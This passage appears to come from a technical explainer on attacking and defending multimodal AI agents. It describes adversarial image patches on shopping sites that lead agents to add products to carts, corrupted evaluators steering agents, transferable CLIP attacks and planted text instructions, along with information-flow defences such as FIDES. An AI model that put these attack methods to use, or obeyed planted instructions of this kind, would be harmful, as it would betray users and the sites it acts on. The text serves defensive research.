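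A similarity of 0.5 is also a weak guarantee. Two embeddings of length one with that similarity are a distance of 1 apart, five times the η in the braking example. Keeping the distance below 0.2 requires a similarity above 0.98. But an image with a radius of 0.455 at σ = 0.5 has an S of about 0.943, so the formula guarantees a similarity of at most 0.89, however small the attack. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such proofs suit single perception components, and that proving anything about a model's whole chain from image to written answer remains difficult.

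### Many decisions in a row

The bound covers one decision, but an agent or robot makes many. If a system withstands an attack with probability p at each of n steps, and the steps are independent, it withstands all of them with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 0.37. To withstand all 100 attacks 99% of the time, the system would need p to be about 0.9999.

The assumption of independence is unsafe when an attacker can choose when to strike. Suppose a robot is perfectly robust at 99 of 100 steps but always fails when attacked at the other, such as the moment it lets go of an object. Its average robustness over the steps is still 0.99. Someone who attacks one step at random succeeds 1% of the time, but someone who knows the weak step succeeds every time.

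Failures can also be concentrated in a few runs. If one run in a hundred fails at every step and the others never fail, the average success rate per step is again 0.99, but 99% of runs have no failures. The same per-step rate is therefore compatible with anywhere from 0% to 99% of runs being free of failures. Testers need to evaluate complete runs and let the attacker choose when to attack.

How much one failure matters depends on the task. A robot arm sometimes recovers after someone removes an adversarial patch, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent.

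### Following an attack through an agent

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, developed a way to trace an attack through the parts of an agent. They draw the agent as a graph, with an arrow wherever one part passes its output to another. For each arrow, they estimate how often an attack would succeed if every later part did what that output suggested. If an attack corrupts 80% of image captions, and the model that chooses actions follows half of the corrupted ones, the arrow out of the captioner gets 0.8 and the arrow out of the action model gets 0.4. The action model has therefore blocked half of the attacks that reached it.

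The 200 attack tasks take place on simulated shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. The attacker is an ordinary user, such as a seller, who can make barely visible changes, with a budget of 16/256, to one product picture that covers less than 5% of the page. The attacker might want the agent to put the product in the shopping cart or misreport its colour. Each test starts on the page with the altered picture, so the success rates assume that the agent reaches that page.

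Most of the tests used an agent that combined GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a public model that captioned images for it. Attacks on the captioner corrupted 92% of the captions, and the agent then carried out the attacker's goal on 31% of tasks. Wu and colleagues added two kinds of component to check this agent. An evaluator reviews a finished attempt and can make the agent try again with written advice. A value function scores several possible actions before the agent takes one.

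| What the attacker corrupts | With an evaluator | With a value function |
|---|---|---|
| The action model's captions | 25% | 26% |
| The checking component's captions | 8% | 8% |
| Both | 36% | 38% |

An evaluator that the attacker couldn't reach blocked some attacks. It accepted harmful first attempts on only 18% of tasks, though second attempts added another 7%. When the attacker could also reach the evaluator, it accepted more harmful attempts, rejected some good ones and wrote advice that led the agent towards the attacker's goal. The rise from 31% to 36% is only about ten of the 200 tasks, but the value function showed the same pattern.

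The attacks that target only the value function show how search can create a weakness. An agent that considers only its top-ranked action may never take a harmful one. If each proposed action has a 2% chance of being harmful, three proposals give about a 6% chance that at least one is, and a corrupted value function may then score it highest. Wu and colleagues conclude that more exploration gives an attacker more opportunity to exploit the agent.

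When Wu and colleagues let the attacker add text to the listing instead of altering its picture, the GPT-4o agent carried out the attacker's goal 40% of the time, even though every user task required looking at the page. Neither the bound Lη nor a hardened image encoder protects against this attack, because the text never passes through the encoder. Nor do they protect against attacks through tool results, saved notes or readings from other sensors, which also bypass the encoder.

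### One public encoder in many products

Attacks computed on a public encoder threaten every product that contains it, and they can work on closed models whose encoders are unknown. Wu and colleagues altered pictures to fool four public CLIP encoders at once, then showed the pictures to agents that used closed models. When the closed model wrote its own captions, the attack corrupted 38% of them and reached the attacker's goal on 19% of tasks. Without captions, it succeeded on 10% of tasks.

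These rates are low partly because the picture is a small part of the page. In a separate simulation where no other text described the picture, doubling the picture's width and shrinking the screenshot to a quarter of its width raised the success rate from 29% to 55%. Xia and colleagues describe later attacks that combined several encoders and made closed models such as GPT-4o write captions of the attacker's choice more than 90% of the time. A model captioning one picture is an easier target than an agent that also reads the page around it.

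Hardening the encoder could make attacks transfer better to other models. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 image classifiers of different designs. They then computed attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of small models from four families, and tried these attacks on 16 larger models. The table shows the larger models' accuracy on 2,000 attacked ImageNet pictures, so lower figures mean better transfer.

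| Attack computed on | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained models | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained models rely on similar, visually meaningful features, such as the head and legs of an ostrich. An attack on one such model has to change those features, which also misleads other models that use them. Attacks on ordinary models mostly change fine textures that robust models ignore. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of robust and fragile features.

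The experiment doesn't show that adversarial training makes its own users less safe. The robust models had trained against changes of only 2/255, while the transferred attacks used 16/255. Direct attacks of 5/255 were enough to leave most of these models with less than 13% accuracy. For ordinary targets, the additional damage was about six points. The models were classifiers, and we don't yet know whether hardened CLIP encoders behave the same way. If they do, a company that hardens its own encoder separately will get less protection than it might expect from having a different encoder, since an attacker could develop the attack on any published robust encoder.

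### Limits outside the model

Developers can restrict what an agent can do instead of relying on training alone. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. An agent restricted in this way can no longer do arbitrary tasks.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES on this principle. It works as follows:

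1. Software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it.
2. Anything the agent derives from several pieces of data gets the strictest combination of their labels. If one file is open to Ann, Ben and Cy and another to Ben, Cy and Di, only Ben and Cy may read a summary of both.
3. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels. For example, the agent may make a payment only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to pay, and may send a message only to people allowed to read its contents.

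With these rules alone, reading one outside email would block many later actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name, which the model can pass on without reading the text. A separate language model with no tools can read the text and put a summary or a detail into another variable.

In the case of the landlord's letter, the separate model could extract the new rent, and the main model could pass it to the payment tool without reading the letter. The rules could allow the amount to come from the letter but require the recipient to come from a trusted source. An instruction in the letter to pay someone else would then have no effect, however the attacker worded it.

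Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 planted instructions, FIDES without the rules carried out 21, and FIDES with the rules carried out none. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored, including attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its actions. They also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. A company would have to label its own data without knowing where attacks will come from, and a wrong label could let an attack through.

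The rules prevented the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. The table shows the share of tasks it completed when nobody attacked it.

| Simulated accounts | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Team chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
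| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Some of this loss comes from the model's mistakes with variables. On travel tasks, replacing GPT-4o with o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised completion from 41% to 68%. But a better model can't recover all of the loss, because the rules block some tasks by design. In about 44% of the banking tasks, the right actions depend on what the data contains, as when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the rules block most of these. Even with a perfect model, FIDES could complete only about 56% of the banking tasks, and it already completed nearly that many.

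Agents that keep data between requests need further rules, because text planted during one request might influence a later one. *SPA* (2026) extends the approach to such agents. The model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Saved results keep their labels, and the planner does not see their contents. Tests on a version of AgentDojo with consecutive requests again showed a trade-off between security and completed tasks.

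The guarantee in FIDES covers how data flows into actions, but the accuracy of that data depends on the model. A planted instruction can still make the separate model write an empty summary or report the wrong rent. The order of the agent's tool calls can also reveal some private information to anyone who observes them.

To allow more tasks, Costa and colleagues propose letting the separate model pass a single yes or no to the main model, though they left this option out of these tests. This limits the attacker's influence to one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction. But if the question is whether an invoice is genuine, changing that one answer is enough for the attacker to succeed. The safety of the payment then depends on how well the separate model withstands an altered invoice, and adversarial training could help with that.
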